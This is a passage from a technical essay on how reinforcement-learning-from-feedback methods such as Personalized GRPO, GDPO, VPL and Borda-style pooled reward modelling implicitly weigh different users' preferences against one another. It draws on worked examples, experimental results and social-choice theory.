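If the history is long enough that one group barely changes μ_p and σ_p, the two parts together give the expected update for the raw reward, divided by σ_p. The mean drops out again, and each cluster has a weight of 1/σ_p. Wang and colleagues' rationale concerns average rewards, so it fits their method poorly. A cluster's average matters only if it affects the standard deviation, as it does for pass-or-fail rewards.

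The paper calls the offset a bias correction and a signal of the cluster's progress. The offset may also affect response length regardless of what the user prefers, because the training objective divides each response's contribution by its length, which stops a constant advantage from cancelling. A positive offset would favour shorter responses, and a negative one would favour longer responses.

### Do the groups mix users?

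In an example from the paper, a majority's rewards average 0.8 and a minority's average 0.3. If GRPO compared both in one group, a typical response for the minority would get a negative advantage because the majority's rewards are higher. Using the minority's own mean would remove this penalty.

But in the paper's algorithm, the model samples each group of responses for one preference and one prompt, so ordinary GRPO already compares the minority's responses only with one another and gives a typical one an advantage near zero. The majority can still dominate by supplying more prompts, but Personalized GRPO doesn't change that.

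GRPO already equalizes users prompt by prompt, which is narrow normalization, while Personalized GRPO equalizes them over their histories, which is closer to broad normalization. Suppose Ana and Ben each score two answers to a medical question and two greetings, and these scores make up their whole histories.

| | Medical answers | Greetings |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's scores | 60, 100 | 89, 91 |
| Ana's advantages, GRPO | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
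| Ana's advantages, own history | −1.66, 1.00 | 0.27, 0.40 |
| Ben's scores | 30, 50 | 30, 50 |
| Ben's advantages, GRPO | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Ben's advantages, own history | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |

Under GRPO, one of Ana's points offsets 10 of Ben's when the model is trained on greetings, but only 0.5 of his when it is trained on medical questions. When each user's history has its own scale, one of her points offsets 0.67 of his in both cases. Her strong preference between medical answers then counts for more than her slight preference between greetings. This is an improvement if the scores mean what they appear to mean.

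Both of Ana's greetings have positive advantages because greetings usually please her. A single update may therefore reinforce the worse greeting if the model sampled it. The small difference between 0.27 and 0.40 determines the direction of training only over many samples.

A scale based on a user's whole history gives less weight to users whose prompts vary more in difficulty, a drawback that GRPO lacks. The variance of a user's rewards is the average variance within prompts plus the variance of the prompt averages. Suppose two users' scores have a standard deviation of 10 within every prompt. One asks questions of similar difficulty, so every prompt averages 50. The other asks both easy and hard questions, and the prompt averages have a standard deviation of 20. Over their whole histories, the standard deviations are 10 and about 22.4, so a point from the first user counts 2.24 times as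 much as a point from the second, even though the second user cares just as much which answer the model gives to each question. A developer could avoid this by basing the scale only on the average variance within prompts.

A user whose answers improve a lot during training also gets a lower weight. The running statistics keep every old reward, so the improvement widens the spread of that user's rewards.

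Wang and colleagues defend giving lower weights to clusters with widely spread rewards because, they argue, such clusters are noisier and their rewards carry less information. This treats raters as measuring instruments, but a stakeholder's rewards might be widely spread because the answers matter a lot to them.

### The film experiment

Wang and colleagues' most detailed test uses MovieLens-1M, a dataset of about a million film ratings by 6,040 people. The model receives a short description of a user and a list of films the user recently watched, then predicts which of four films the user watched next. A correct prediction earns a reward of 1, and using the required output format earns another 0.1. The researchers grouped users into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation.

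They compared several methods on the same language model. Stratified GRPO calculates each cluster's mean and standard deviation from the current batch instead of the cluster's history. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which infers each user's preferences from a few of their choices.

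| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.7190 | 0.125 |
| Stratified GRPO | 0.7366 | 0.112 |
| VPL | 0.7531 | 0.232 |
| Personalized GRPO, ten clusters | 0.7566 | 0.113 |
| Personalized GRPO, one cluster | 0.7299 | 0.101 |
| Personalized GRPO, random clusters | 0.7203 | 0.184 |

Personalized GRPO is 3.8 percentage points more accurate than GRPO. VPL comes within half a point of Personalized GRPO but performs much less evenly across clusters. With randomly assigned clusters, Personalized GRPO is barely more accurate than GRPO, and its accuracy falls steadily as the researchers replace more of the real cluster labels with random ones. This suggests that the content of the clusters matters, not just the use of running statistics.

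The evidence on fairness between clusters is weaker. Stratified GRPO has a slightly smaller gap than Personalized GRPO, although the paper describes Personalized GRPO as the most equitable. The last two rows also suggest that the gaps vary a lot by chance. A random cluster is a random sample of all users, so its mean and standard deviation should soon approach those of a single cluster of everyone, and Wang and colleagues treat the two set-ups as equivalent. Yet the gaps for these set-ups differ by 0.083, about seven times the 0.012 difference between GRPO and Personalized GRPO. Unless the researchers measured the gaps for the two set-ups over different clusters, the smaller difference is very weak evidence that GRPO and Personalized GRPO differ in fairness.

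The difference in accuracy between Personalized GRPO and GRPO had a p-value of 0.009. The significance test compared the two methods' answers to the same items, so it accounts for chance in which items were included but not for random variation between training runs.

The paper also reports accuracies of 65.77 percent for Personalized GRPO and 63.79 percent for GRPO, again with four films to choose from. This advantage of 2.0 points is only about half as large as the one in the table. These accuracies come from a separate report, in which the researchers then increased the number of films, so they shouldn't be mixed with the table's figures.

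### Why accuracy can't test the exchange rate

None of these figures shows whether the clusters have the right weights. Average accuracy counts every correct guess equally, regardless of the user, and the gap between clusters is measured in the same unit. If a good recommendation mattered ten times as much to one cluster as to another, both figures would stay the same.

A developer who accepts average accuracy as the goal has already decided how to weigh one user's gains against another's losses, because one correct guess offsets one incorrect guess. Dividing by a different σ_p for each cluster can only move the objective away from that goal. If Personalized GRPO is still more accurate, it must be because it optimizes better, perhaps by weighting prompts differently or learning more steadily.

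The clusters' weights also can't have differed much. Suppose the model guesses correctly for 66 percent of the worst-served cluster's prompts and 78 percent of the best-served cluster's, which is about the gap under GRPO. The standard deviations are then 0.47 and 0.41, so a correct guess for the best-served cluster counts only about 14 percent more than one for the worst-served. Serving one cluster well also conflicts little with serving another, since the model reads a description of each user and can recommend different films to different people.

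In this experiment, "easy to satisfy" really means easy to predict. The reward doesn't depend on how much anybody liked a film.

The same is true of the paper's writing tasks. In one, the model writes book reviews and earns rewards for resembling a real review. The clusters are the real reviews' star ratings, so the "preference groups" are five-star reviews, four-star reviews and so on. Two judge models preferred Personalized GRPO's book reviews to GRPO's 67 to 75 percent of the time, depending on the judge and its instructions. For music descriptions, the range was 50 to 56 percent. These results are evidence about the quality of the text, but not about how much one reader's satisfaction should count against another's.

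### Normalizing each objective separately

Other recent work normalizes different rewards for the same response, such as one for a correct answer and one for the right format. *GDPO* (2026) z-scores each reward within the group, adds the results, and then normalizes the totals over the whole batch. It aims to keep distinctions that GRPO loses by adding the rewards first. (Wang and colleagues also compare their method with a different GDPO, from 2025, which trains on pairwise choices.)

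For example, suppose the model samples two responses and one fails both tests. If the other passes one test, the summed rewards are 0 and 1. If it passes both, they are 0 and 2. GRPO normalizes both pairs to −1 and 1. With separate normalization, passing one test still gives −1 and 1, but passing both gives −2 and 2 before the normalization over the batch.

In a tool-use experiment, training with GDPO improved both the correctness and the format of answers more than training with GRPO. Other researchers soon adopted the method. *APE* (2026) uses it to train models that improve prompts for image generation, where a vision-language model scores each image on several criteria. *Decomposer* (2026) uses it to keep high-variance rewards from dominating the total when training a model that turns symbolic music into programs.

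Normalizing each reward separately changes what the developer's weights mean. Z-scoring cancels any weight applied beforehand, so the developer has to apply the weights afterwards, as *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) does in training a search agent. Even with equal weights, passing one test can then count for more than passing another. If four of eight responses are correct and seven have the right format, the normalized scores for correct and incorrect answers differ by 2.00, while those for good and bad format differ by 3.02. In this group, a formatting mistake lowers the total score about one and a half times as much as a wrong answer.

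The final normalization over the batch doesn't undo this, because it treats all the totals alike. A developer who dislikes the result can change the weights, since both rewards stand for things the developer wants.

GDPO's formula is the same whether the rewards come from automatic tests or from people, but with people it compares their interests. If the three rewards are Ana's, Amy's and Ben's original scores for A, B and C, GDPO's totals before the batch step are the sums of z-scores from the earlier example, and A wins again.

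### A "true" advantage for each user

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, extend GDPO to users with different preferences. Their system trains agents, which are models that plan and use tools. If two users ask for a day trip in Tokyo, one might want museums and the other anime shops. The system gives each plan a general reward for quality and a personal reward for how well it suits the user.

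It z-scores the general reward within the group, as GRPO does. For the personal reward, it keeps a moving average m_u and variance v_u for each user u, and calculates

(R − b) / √v_u, where b = max(group mean, m_u − γ√v_u).

The advantage used in training is a weighted sum of the general and personal results. The baseline b is usually the mean of the group, but it can't fall more than γ standard deviations below the user's past average. Suppose a user's rewards average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, γ is 1, and two new plans score 20 and 30. Their mean is 25, but b is 40, so the advantages are −2 and −1 instead of −0.5 and 0.5. The system discourages both plans because both are poor by this user's standards. (The paper says that the rule stops the baseline from drifting too far above the user's history, but taking a maximum sets a floor, not a ceiling.)

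The difference between the two advantages is 1 with either baseline, so the user's weight again depends mostly on the standard deviation. The variance is a moving average of within-batch variances. If each batch contains only one of a user's prompts, differences between easy and hard prompts don't lower that user's weight, though they can in Personalized GRPO.

The paper's theoretical argument defines the true normalized advantage for user u and request q as

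(R − V_u(q)) / σ_u(q),

where V_u(q) and σ_u(q) are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that user and request. It then shows that GRPO can deviate from this advantage, while the new method stays close to it if the user's history predicts their average reward well.

The proof assumes that GRPO uses a mean and standard deviation pooled across users. If each group of responses comes from one user and one request, as in Wang and colleagues' algorithm, GRPO estimates V_u(q) and σ_u(q) directly and doesn't have this bias. The new method divides by √v_u, which comes from many requests, so ordinary GRPO may be more accurate by the paper's own definition. The proof avoids this problem by also using σ_u(q) in the new method's formula.

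Even without that problem, the proof couldn't show that dividing by each user's standard deviation is right, because the definition of the true advantage already includes that division. Zhang and colleagues first define the true advantage as R − V_u(q), then divide it by the user's standard deviation because GRPO and their own method both use normalized advantages. If they had divided everyone's advantage by one shared number instead, the same kind of proof would show that separate standard deviations introduce a bias. To prefer one definition, we would need a reason based on how users' gains compare.

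Another of their theorems, which needs no such comparison, shows that choosing a plan separately for each user is never worse than giving everyone the same plan. This is true for any exchange rate, because one user's trip doesn't restrict another's.

On a personal-assistant benchmark, the full system scored 0.7708. It scored 0.7225 with GRPO in place of the new training method, and 0.7247 with a version like GDPO that lacked the user histories. The histories seem to help. But the score averages marks for personalization, proactivity and procedure, and counts every user's marks equally, so, like accuracy on films, it can't test the exchange rate between users.

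### Replacing rewards with win probabilities

VPL dealt with differences in scale in another way. Poddar and colleagues learned a reward function for each user from pairwise choices, using the standard model in which the probability of choosing A over B is

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 50 to both, as in the paper's example, doesn't change it. A difference of 1 gives a probability of 73 percent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 percent. If a user always chooses the same way, a larger difference always fits the choices slightly better, so the data place no upper limit on it.

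In practice, the learned rewards had vastly different scales for different users. Poddar and colleagues argued for correcting this because the differences in scale made it harder to train one policy for many users, and because rewards that weren't directly comparable made it hard to see where users disagreed.

One method replaces each option's reward with the average probability that the user would prefer it to other options in the data. The robot simulations used 1,000 options for comparison. The new rewards all lie between 0 and 1, and they worked better than the original rewards in a task where a robot navigates a maze to the user's preferred location.

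Poddar and colleagues also tried simpler corrections. Dividing each user's rewards by their mean was, they wrote, "catastrophic". This isn't surprising, because the model leaves the zero point arbitrary. If the mean is close to zero, the division inflates the rewards enormously, and if it is negative, the division reverses the user's preferences. Dividing by the maximum reward worked reasonably well, and in a task with a robot arm it worked about as well as using win probabilities, but they considered it unprincipled.

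Sharing a range doesn't make different people's win probabilities comparable in the way that adding them requires. Suppose Ana, Amy and Ben always choose the response they score higher. For Ana and Amy, A beats both other responses, B beats one and C beats none, so their new rewards for A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0. Ben's are 0, 0.5 and 1. The totals are 2, 1.5 and 1, so A wins. Ben's preference for C over A now counts as much as Ana's for A over C, although his scores for the two differed by 50 and hers by 7. If Ben chose less consistently, his probabilities would move toward 0.5 and he would have even less influence.

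Poddar and colleagues' policy receives information about each user's preferences and can act differently for each user. They didn't use the probabilities to choose a single default for everyone. The rescaling therefore served mainly to make training easier, and higher success rates are good evidence that it did. A developer who added the same probabilities together to choose a default would need a different argument for rescaling.

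### A jury that only ranks

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) also learns a separate reward model for each person but never sums their rewards. The aim is to keep an AI system up to date with society's changing values without retraining it. Each person's reward model is a weighted combination of shared reward functions, so adding someone new requires only a few weights. Each model in a jury ranks the candidate responses, and a voting rule picks the winner from the rankings.

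This doesn't put the jurors' rewards on a common scale, but the vote is unaffected because the scale of a juror's rewards doesn't change that juror's ranking. Scale does matter while the system learns the weights, because larger weights represent more consistent choices. If the system added up rewards instead of counting rankings, jurors who chose more consistently would have more influence.

Freedman rescales the jurors' weights only to prove a limit on how far the jury's values can lag behind the population's. The proof scales each juror's weight vector to length one, so the distance between two jurors reflects the relative importance they give to different things, not how strongly they care overall.

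Rankings don't require an exchange rate, but they discard information about how much each juror would gain. With Ana, Amy and Ben as the jury, any rule that follows the majority's first choice picks A, whether Ben would gain 5 points or 50 from C.

The developer also has to choose a voting rule. Freedman tested four of them on juries of simulated people, whose moral priorities were meant to resemble those of the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. When all the jurors came from the same century, the four rules had the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. When the jury mixed all three centuries, they had the same one for only one of three questions. On a question about gender equality, plurality voting and instant-runoff voting most often chose one response, while the Borda count and Copeland's method most often chose another. The Borda count gives a response points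 for every alternative ranked below it, and Copeland's method counts how many alternatives it beats in a majority vote. Both use more of each ranking than plurality voting, which counts only first choices.

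## Comparisons hidden in pairwise choices

Most developers who train on human feedback ask people which of two responses is better, not how many points each deserves. Nobody can then use a rating scale strictly or leniently, and there is no mean or standard deviation to remove. But most training methods convert the choices into numerical rewards, and the conversion has to give each person's rewards a unit, so these methods still set an exchange rate between people. A system can reach a decision without adding up anyone's utilities, as Freedman's jury does by only ranking.

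### Only the product is visible

The conversion depends on people being inconsistent. If Ines always picked the response she liked better, her choices would reveal a ranking and nothing more. In practice people waver between responses they like almost equally and seldom waver when one is much better, so the frequency of a choice carries some information about the size of the preference. The Bradley–Terry model, which VPL also used, turns this into a formula. In a version that lets people differ in consistency, the probability that person i chooses X over Y is

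σ(ηᵢ · (uᵢ(X) − uᵢ(Y))), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here ηᵢ is the person's inverse temperature, which measures how reliably their choices follow the difference in value. When ηᵢ is zero, they choose either response with equal probability. As ηᵢ grows, they come closer to always choosing the response they prefer.

The inverse temperature and the utility gap appear only as a product, so dividing ηᵢ by ten and multiplying all of person i's utilities by ten leaves every choice probability the same. Like her choices among gambles, Ines's choices over many pairs can show that one of her utility gaps is twice another, but they leave her unit of utility arbitrary.

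Suppose Ines and Walter each choose X over Y 90 percent of the time. Solving σ(t) = 0.9 gives t = ln 9, or about 2.2, for both of them. If some scale did work the same way for both, their situations might still look like this:

| | Inverse temperature | Utility gap between X and Y | Product | Chooses X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.1 | 22 | 2.2 | 90% |
| Walter | 2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 90% |

Ines needs the chatbot for her work and cares a great deal, but she answers in a hurry. Walter barely cares but reads closely. A developer who sets the inverse temperature to 1 for everybody records a gap of 2.2 between X and Y for each of them. If Walter had preferred Y with the same consistency, the two gaps would cancel and the developer would call X and Y a tie, even though Ines would lose twenty times as much from Y as Walter would gain.

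The model is equivalent to adding random noise to each response's utility and choosing the response with the higher total. The noise in the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.8/ηᵢ, which is 18 for Ines and 0.9 for Walter, so each person's utility gap is 1.2 standard deviations of their own noise. Assuming a common temperature therefore divides each person's utilities by the spread of their errors, whereas z-scoring divides by the spread of their scores. If Ines slowed down and doubled her inverse temperature, she would choose X almost 99 percent of the time, and her recorded gap would double to 4.4. This would give her preference twice the weight, even though she cared no more than before.

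### Just-noticeable differences

Some economists have defended a unit of this kind. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth proposed that the smallest increase in pleasure a person can perceive should count equally for everybody, and in the 1970s Yew-Kwang Ng used the same idea as a basis for adding up utilities. Psychologists call such a step a just-noticeable difference, and often define it as the difference a person detects 75 percent of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model this is ln 3, or about 1.1 noise units. A 90 percent preference is then exactly two just-noticeable differences for Ines, Walter and anyone else. A developer who assumes one temperature for all makes Edgeworth's comparison, usually without having considered it.

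The usual objection to treating just-noticeable differences as equal units is that it favours people with fine discrimination. A taster who can distinguish twenty grades of wine between the worst and the best gets ten times the weight of one who can distinguish two, even if both would be equally sorry to lose the best bottle. Feedback data add another difficulty, because Edgeworth's steps were in felt pleasure, whereas an annotator's noise also comes from fatigue, piecework pay or reading in a second language. Even someone who accepts just-noticeable differences of feeling as the right unit would have to show that errors in judging text measure them.

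The unit can appear even in work that sets out to make aggregation explicit. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) describe each person by a list of weights on the features of a response and model everyone's choices with an inverse temperature of 1. They then multiply each person's list by a welfare weight, which a planner chooses, and add the lists. But as with Freedman's jurors, larger feature weights also mean more consistent choices, so a careful reader's tastes count for more than a hasty reader's under the same welfare weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues justify adding utilities by citing Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which does not specify the welfare weights.

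Wojtowicz and colleagues also study two rules that avoid this. One lets people vote on each question the model will face, and the other picks a person at random and deploys the model that suits that person best. Multiplying every number on someone's list by ten changes neither result. They wanted rules under which nobody gains by misreporting, and people have no reason to inflate their numbers when a rule ignores how large those numbers are.

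### Why pooled training produces Borda scores

Ordinary reward modelling fits one reward r(y) per response to everybody's choices, as if a single person had made them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a short proof of what this fit produces.

Write P(y ≻ z) for the share of people who choose y over z, and D(z) for the probability that z is drawn for a comparison. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The derivative of this loss with respect to r(y) is

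D(y) · Σ D(z) · [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)],

where the sum runs over all responses z. At the minimum it is zero, which means that

Σ D(z) · P(y ≻ z) = Σ D(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is the Borda score of y, its average win rate against a randomly drawn response. The right side is an increasing function of r(y), the same for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score gets a higher reward. Ernst Zermelo published this identity in 1929, in a paper on tournament results. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that Direct Preference Optimization, which does not train a separate reward model, also ranks responses by Borda score.

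The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward that can be set independently for each response. A real reward model scores all responses with shared parameters, and it can even rank a response below one that everybody likes less.

Suppose Ana, Amy and Ben always choose the response they scored higher. The average win rates against the other two responses are then 67 percent for A, 50 percent for B and 33 percent for C, so A wins, as it did when their win probabilities served as rewards. If the developer samples the three responses equally often, the fitted rewards are 0.47 for A, 0 for B and −0.47 for C. These rewards predict that a person chooses A over C 72 percent of the time, although each of the three people either always or never does.

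For people who choose consistently, Borda scoring is another per-person normalization. Each person adds to a response's score the share of sampled responses they rank below it, which in effect replaces their utilities with percentiles. This compares people by treating a rise past the same share of sampled responses as worth the same to everyone.

The weights therefore depend on which responses the developer samples. Ben ranks the earlier response D between C and A, while Ana and Amy rank it last. If all four responses are equally common, A still wins. If D makes up more than 40 percent of the sample and the rest is evenly divided, C wins. Shirali and colleagues checked how often this could matter for real opinions, using 1,519 questions from Pew surveys. Changing how the answer options are sampled could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136.

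### What noise adds

Noise in the choices restores some information about intensity. Suppose Ana, Amy and Ben choose by the Bradley–Terry model, with their raw scores as utilities and the same inverse temperature per point. For each person, the average win rates of each response against the other two are as follows.

| Inverse temperature | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 48% | 57% | C |
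| 0.2 | 49% | 52% | 49% | B |
| 1 | 63% | 54% | 34% | A |
| No noise | 67% | 50% | 33% | A |

Each person's scores are the same in every row. At 0.1, Ana picks A over C only 67 percent of the time, while Ben picks C over A 99 percent of the time, and his stronger preference decides the outcome. At 1, all three are nearly certain, and Ben is outvoted. This happens because σ is nearly linear for small gaps, so win rates behave like averages of utility, but it flattens for large gaps, so no preference can count for more than one vote, however strong it is.

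Shirali and colleagues give a similar example with two types of user, where doubling the temperature reverses the order of two responses. They also show that the pooled method can favour responses that nobody strongly prefers. In their example, one third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average reward, but medium ones have the highest Borda score because they win 50.3 percent of comparisons with each of the others. Whether this is a fault depends on what one wants from a default. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes Borda as selecting the response that no group strongly opposes, and reports the standing criticism that it rewards blandness.

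### How much welfare can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) quantify the loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility a given training method achieves. They assume that everyone has utilities between 0 and 1 and the same inverse temperature η.

When each person makes only one comparison, some loss is unavoidable. To reproduce the construction behind this result, let η be 10 and suppose 9.1 percent of users give one special response a utility of 1 and all others 0. The remaining users give the special response 0 and all others 0.02. The minority nearly always choose the special response and the majority choose it 45 percent of the time, so it wins 50 percent of its comparisons overall. Every other response also wins half its comparisons. The choices therefore don't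 distinguish the special response, even though its average utility is 0.091, against 0.018 for the others. With many responses to choose from, a developer will almost always pick a different one and get a fifth of the available utility.

The loss comes from the flattening of σ. The minority's gap is 50 times as large as the majority's, but it moves the choice probability only ten times as far from one half. In general the unavoidable factor is

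(η / 2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is 1.08 when η is 1, 5.0 when η is 10, and close to η/2 from there on. Pooled training does worse. Without a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model, it puts all its probability on the Borda winner, and for large η its worst-case loss is at least about η. Gölz and colleagues prove that it can't exceed the square of the unavoidable factor, provided that the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently.

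The worst-case loss of Nash learning from human feedback is exactly the unavoidable factor. The method treats training as a game between two players, without fitting a single reward. Each player proposes a policy and scores when people prefer its response to the other's. The method looks for a policy that no rival beats on average. For Ana, Amy and Ben, that policy always gives A, which wins a majority against both alternatives. In the earlier cycle, where Y beat X, Z beat Y and X beat Z, it gives X and Z 40 percent of the time each and Y 20 percent. The loss is bounded because the policy with the highest average utility is one of the rivals, so it doesn't beat the Nash policy on average. The flattening of σ can hide a utility advantage of at most the factor above, so the loss can't be larger.

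These are worst cases, and an ordinary disagreement can lower the average score far less. On raw scores, choosing A over C reduces the average for Ana, Amy and Ben from 80 to 68, a factor of 1.18.

### The premises compare people

A bound on average utility requires utilities that can be averaged across people, and the two assumptions make this possible. Choices reveal only the product of inverse temperature and utility gap, so giving everyone the same η determines how much each person's gaps count in the average. In the example with the special response, suppose the minority have an inverse temperature of 100 and give that response a utility of 0.1. They would make the same choices as before, and all utilities would still lie between 0 and 1. But the special response would now have an average utility of 0.009, half that of the other responses, so the developer who missed it would have done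 well.

The limits of 0 and 1 are also a comparison, though a looser one, because they mean that nobody's best and worst responses can be more than η noise units apart. Gölz and colleagues point out that this is weaker than range normalization, because it doesn't require anyone to reach either end. Distortion is also a ratio, so it needs a meaningful zero. If we add 1 to everybody's utilities in the original example, all choices and differences stay the same, but the loss drops from a factor of 5 to a factor of 1.07.

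The guarantee depends heavily on a shared temperature. In the older theory, where people choose without noise, the worst-case loss grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of options, even when rules may randomize and utilities are normalized. Gölz and colleagues avoid this growth by inferring the strength of people's preferences from how inconsistently they choose, which works only if the same inconsistency indicates the same strength of preference for everyone.

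Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, explicitly assume a common inverse temperature. They extend the Nash learning guarantee to many overlapping groups of users at once, with a single policy whose responses may depend on a user's groups. In a test on human ratings of four coffees, where each respondent supplied one simulated comparison, the loss in the worst-off group averaged a factor of 1.08, against 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. They measured this loss by averaging different people's ratings, which also assumes those ratings are comparable. Their most robust result is that if nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the policy is free to give it, the group's loss vanishes as data accumulate. The exchange rate hardly matters in such a group, because nobody has to give anything up for anybody else.

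### The reply of 2026

Gölz and colleagues' harsher results concern training that must stay near a reference model. The worst-case loss from pooled training then grows at least exponentially with η, and if the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each comparison independently, no function of η limits the loss. The example behind the exponential result has three responses, one of which appears in almost all comparisons although the reference model almost never produces it. The reward model fits the comparisons with that response well but ranks the other two in the wrong order. The limit on departure from the reference model then restricts the policy to those two.

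In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced the exponential loss to this mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the reference model produces. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The 2026 team capped extreme rewards and found that, in a representative range of penalty strengths, the worst-case loss grows roughly as η times a bound on the mismatch, measured on a log scale. If the compared responses and the model's responses have the same distribution, the loss is proportional to η, which is the best possible up to a constant. The 2026 paper describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

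This is a good answer to the exponential bound, and it gives developers a practical reason to collect comparisons on the reference model's own responses. It is also consistent with the earlier results, since a constant factor leaves room for pooled training to be about twice as bad as Nash learning. But it doesn't bear on the exchange rate. The subtitle calls standard training "a decent utilitarian aligner", but the sum it nearly maximizes scales utilities so that everyone has the same inverse temperature. If Ines and Walter differ in how reliably they choose, a policy can come close to maximizing that sum and still put Walter's whims ahead of Ines's work.

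### What richer data can identify

Pooled choices leave even people's rankings uncertain. In two-way votes, Ana, Amy and Ben give A two thirds against B, A two thirds against C, and B two thirds against C. Six people could produce the same shares if two ranked the responses ABC and the other four ranked them ACB, BAC, BCA and CAB, one each. None of the six shares Ben's ranking. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues note in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) that infinitely many mixtures of people fit the same shares. They train a small set of reward functions whose rankings reproduce the shares, without trying to recover the real people's rankings. A system can then answer each request with a policy trained on one of these functions, drawn at random in proportion to its weight. This method uses only the order of each function's rewards, so it needs no common unit,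 and it gives strong and weak preferences the same chance of being followed.

If a population splits evenly between X and Y, one choice per person can't show whether everyone is indifferent or half strongly prefer X and half strongly prefer Y. Asking each person twice, with independent noise each time, helps distinguish these cases. If everyone is indifferent, the probability that a person chooses X both times is 0.25. If half the population choose X 90 percent of the time and half choose it 10 percent of the time, the probability is (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41. Shirali and colleagues use such repeated choices to estimate how much people's reward gaps vary, and use the estimate to correct Direct Preference Optimization. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that two comparisons per person can, under mild conditions, identify the whole distribution of types in a population, and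 that asking for the best of three responses can do much the same.

None of this separates temperature from utility. In the standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model to three options, the probability of each choice still depends only on the product of ηᵢ and the utilities. So a developer recovers the distribution of preferences in units of each rater's noise.

This is clearest in the richest data that Shirali and colleagues consider, where every type of user judges every pair and the method keeps only the unanimous verdicts. The odds that a unanimous verdict favours X are e raised to the sum of everyone's gaps, so training on these verdicts recovers the sum of rewards exactly. In an experiment with simulated users, this raised the reward model's agreement with the true average reward from 89.6 to 93.9 percent. But the gaps in that sum are the products ηᵢ · (uᵢ(X) − uᵢ(Y)). If Ines prefers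 X and Walter prefers Y, each with 90 percent consistency, they agree on X with probability 0.9 × 0.1 and on Y with probability 0.1 × 0.9. The method therefore scores X and Y as tied, even though the gap is 22 points for one of them and 1.1 for the other.

Response times come closest to adding new information, because people tend to answer faster when they have a strong preference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains a reward model to give larger reward gaps to the faster ones. In simulations, it matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61 to 83 percent of the data. It compares times only within groups, such as one annotator's answers, because some people are quicker than others. This helps identify which of Ines's preferences are stronger, but doesn't show whether hers are stronger than Walter's.

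A developer could try to go further with a drift-diffusion model, which Kaufmann and colleagues use to simulate some of their data. In this model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, then chooses. People with a low threshold answer quickly and make more errors. People also make errors when evidence builds up slowly, but they take a long time to answer. With both choices and response times, the developer can tell these cases apart. They could then find that Ines is hasty rather than indifferent, and correct for her haste. But the speed at which evidence builds up depends both on how much a person cares and on how easily they see the difference between two texts, and the developer can't separate these two influences using only choices and response times.

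## Whether the hard to please and the easy to please should count equally

Suppose Ben asks why A became the default, when C would have raised his score by 50 points and lowered Ana's and Amy's by only 7 each. A developer who z-scored the ratings could answer with this argument:

1. Each person should count equally.
2. People count equally when their normalized scores have the same spread.
3. The scores contain no better evidence of how strongly each person feels.

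So the developer should divide each person's scores by that person's standard deviation.

The strength of this argument depends on what the normalized scores are for. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* distinguishes three possible aims. On a factual reading, normalized scores show how strongly people really feel compared with one another. On a fairness reading, a developer should use them even if some people feel more strongly than others. On an agreement reading, there is no fact about how people's feelings compare, and the scores only give people who want different things a common scale for reaching a fair compromise. The paper's example of this is range voting, in which voters score every candidate between the same two limits.

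The fairness reading doesn't depend on the premise about evidence, because its rule applies regardless of how much Ben and Ana actually care. That premise isn't enough for the factual reading, since a lack of evidence that Ben cares more than Ana isn't evidence that they care equally. The agreement reading requires the stronger claim that there is no fact about who cares more. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't choose between the readings, and they disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how moral theories really compare.

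### Equal people and equal influence

Few people would say that Ben counts for less than Ana, but a utilitarian and a defender of z-scoring mean different things by counting people equally. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), discusses a utilitarian who gives each unit of happiness the same weight, whether it is an animal's or a person's. Animals may still affect this utilitarian's decisions less, because they generally have less happiness at stake. By that standard, if points mean the same for everyone, Ben's gain should outweigh what Ana and Amy lose, and z-scoring is unfair to him.

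The defender can reply that somebody has to choose the unit, and that the choice can give one side control. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give an example with average and total utilitarianism, which judge a population by its average and its total well-being. Suppose a person who is unsure between them assumes that both theories have the same amount at stake in a world with one inhabitant. In a world of billions, total utilitarianism then has far more at stake and determines almost every decision that affects the size of the population, even if the person thinks it much less likely to be true. If the person instead assumes equal stakes in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism determines almost every such decision. A developer who treats everybody's raw points as equal has also chosen how the scales compare, and that choice gives Ben control.

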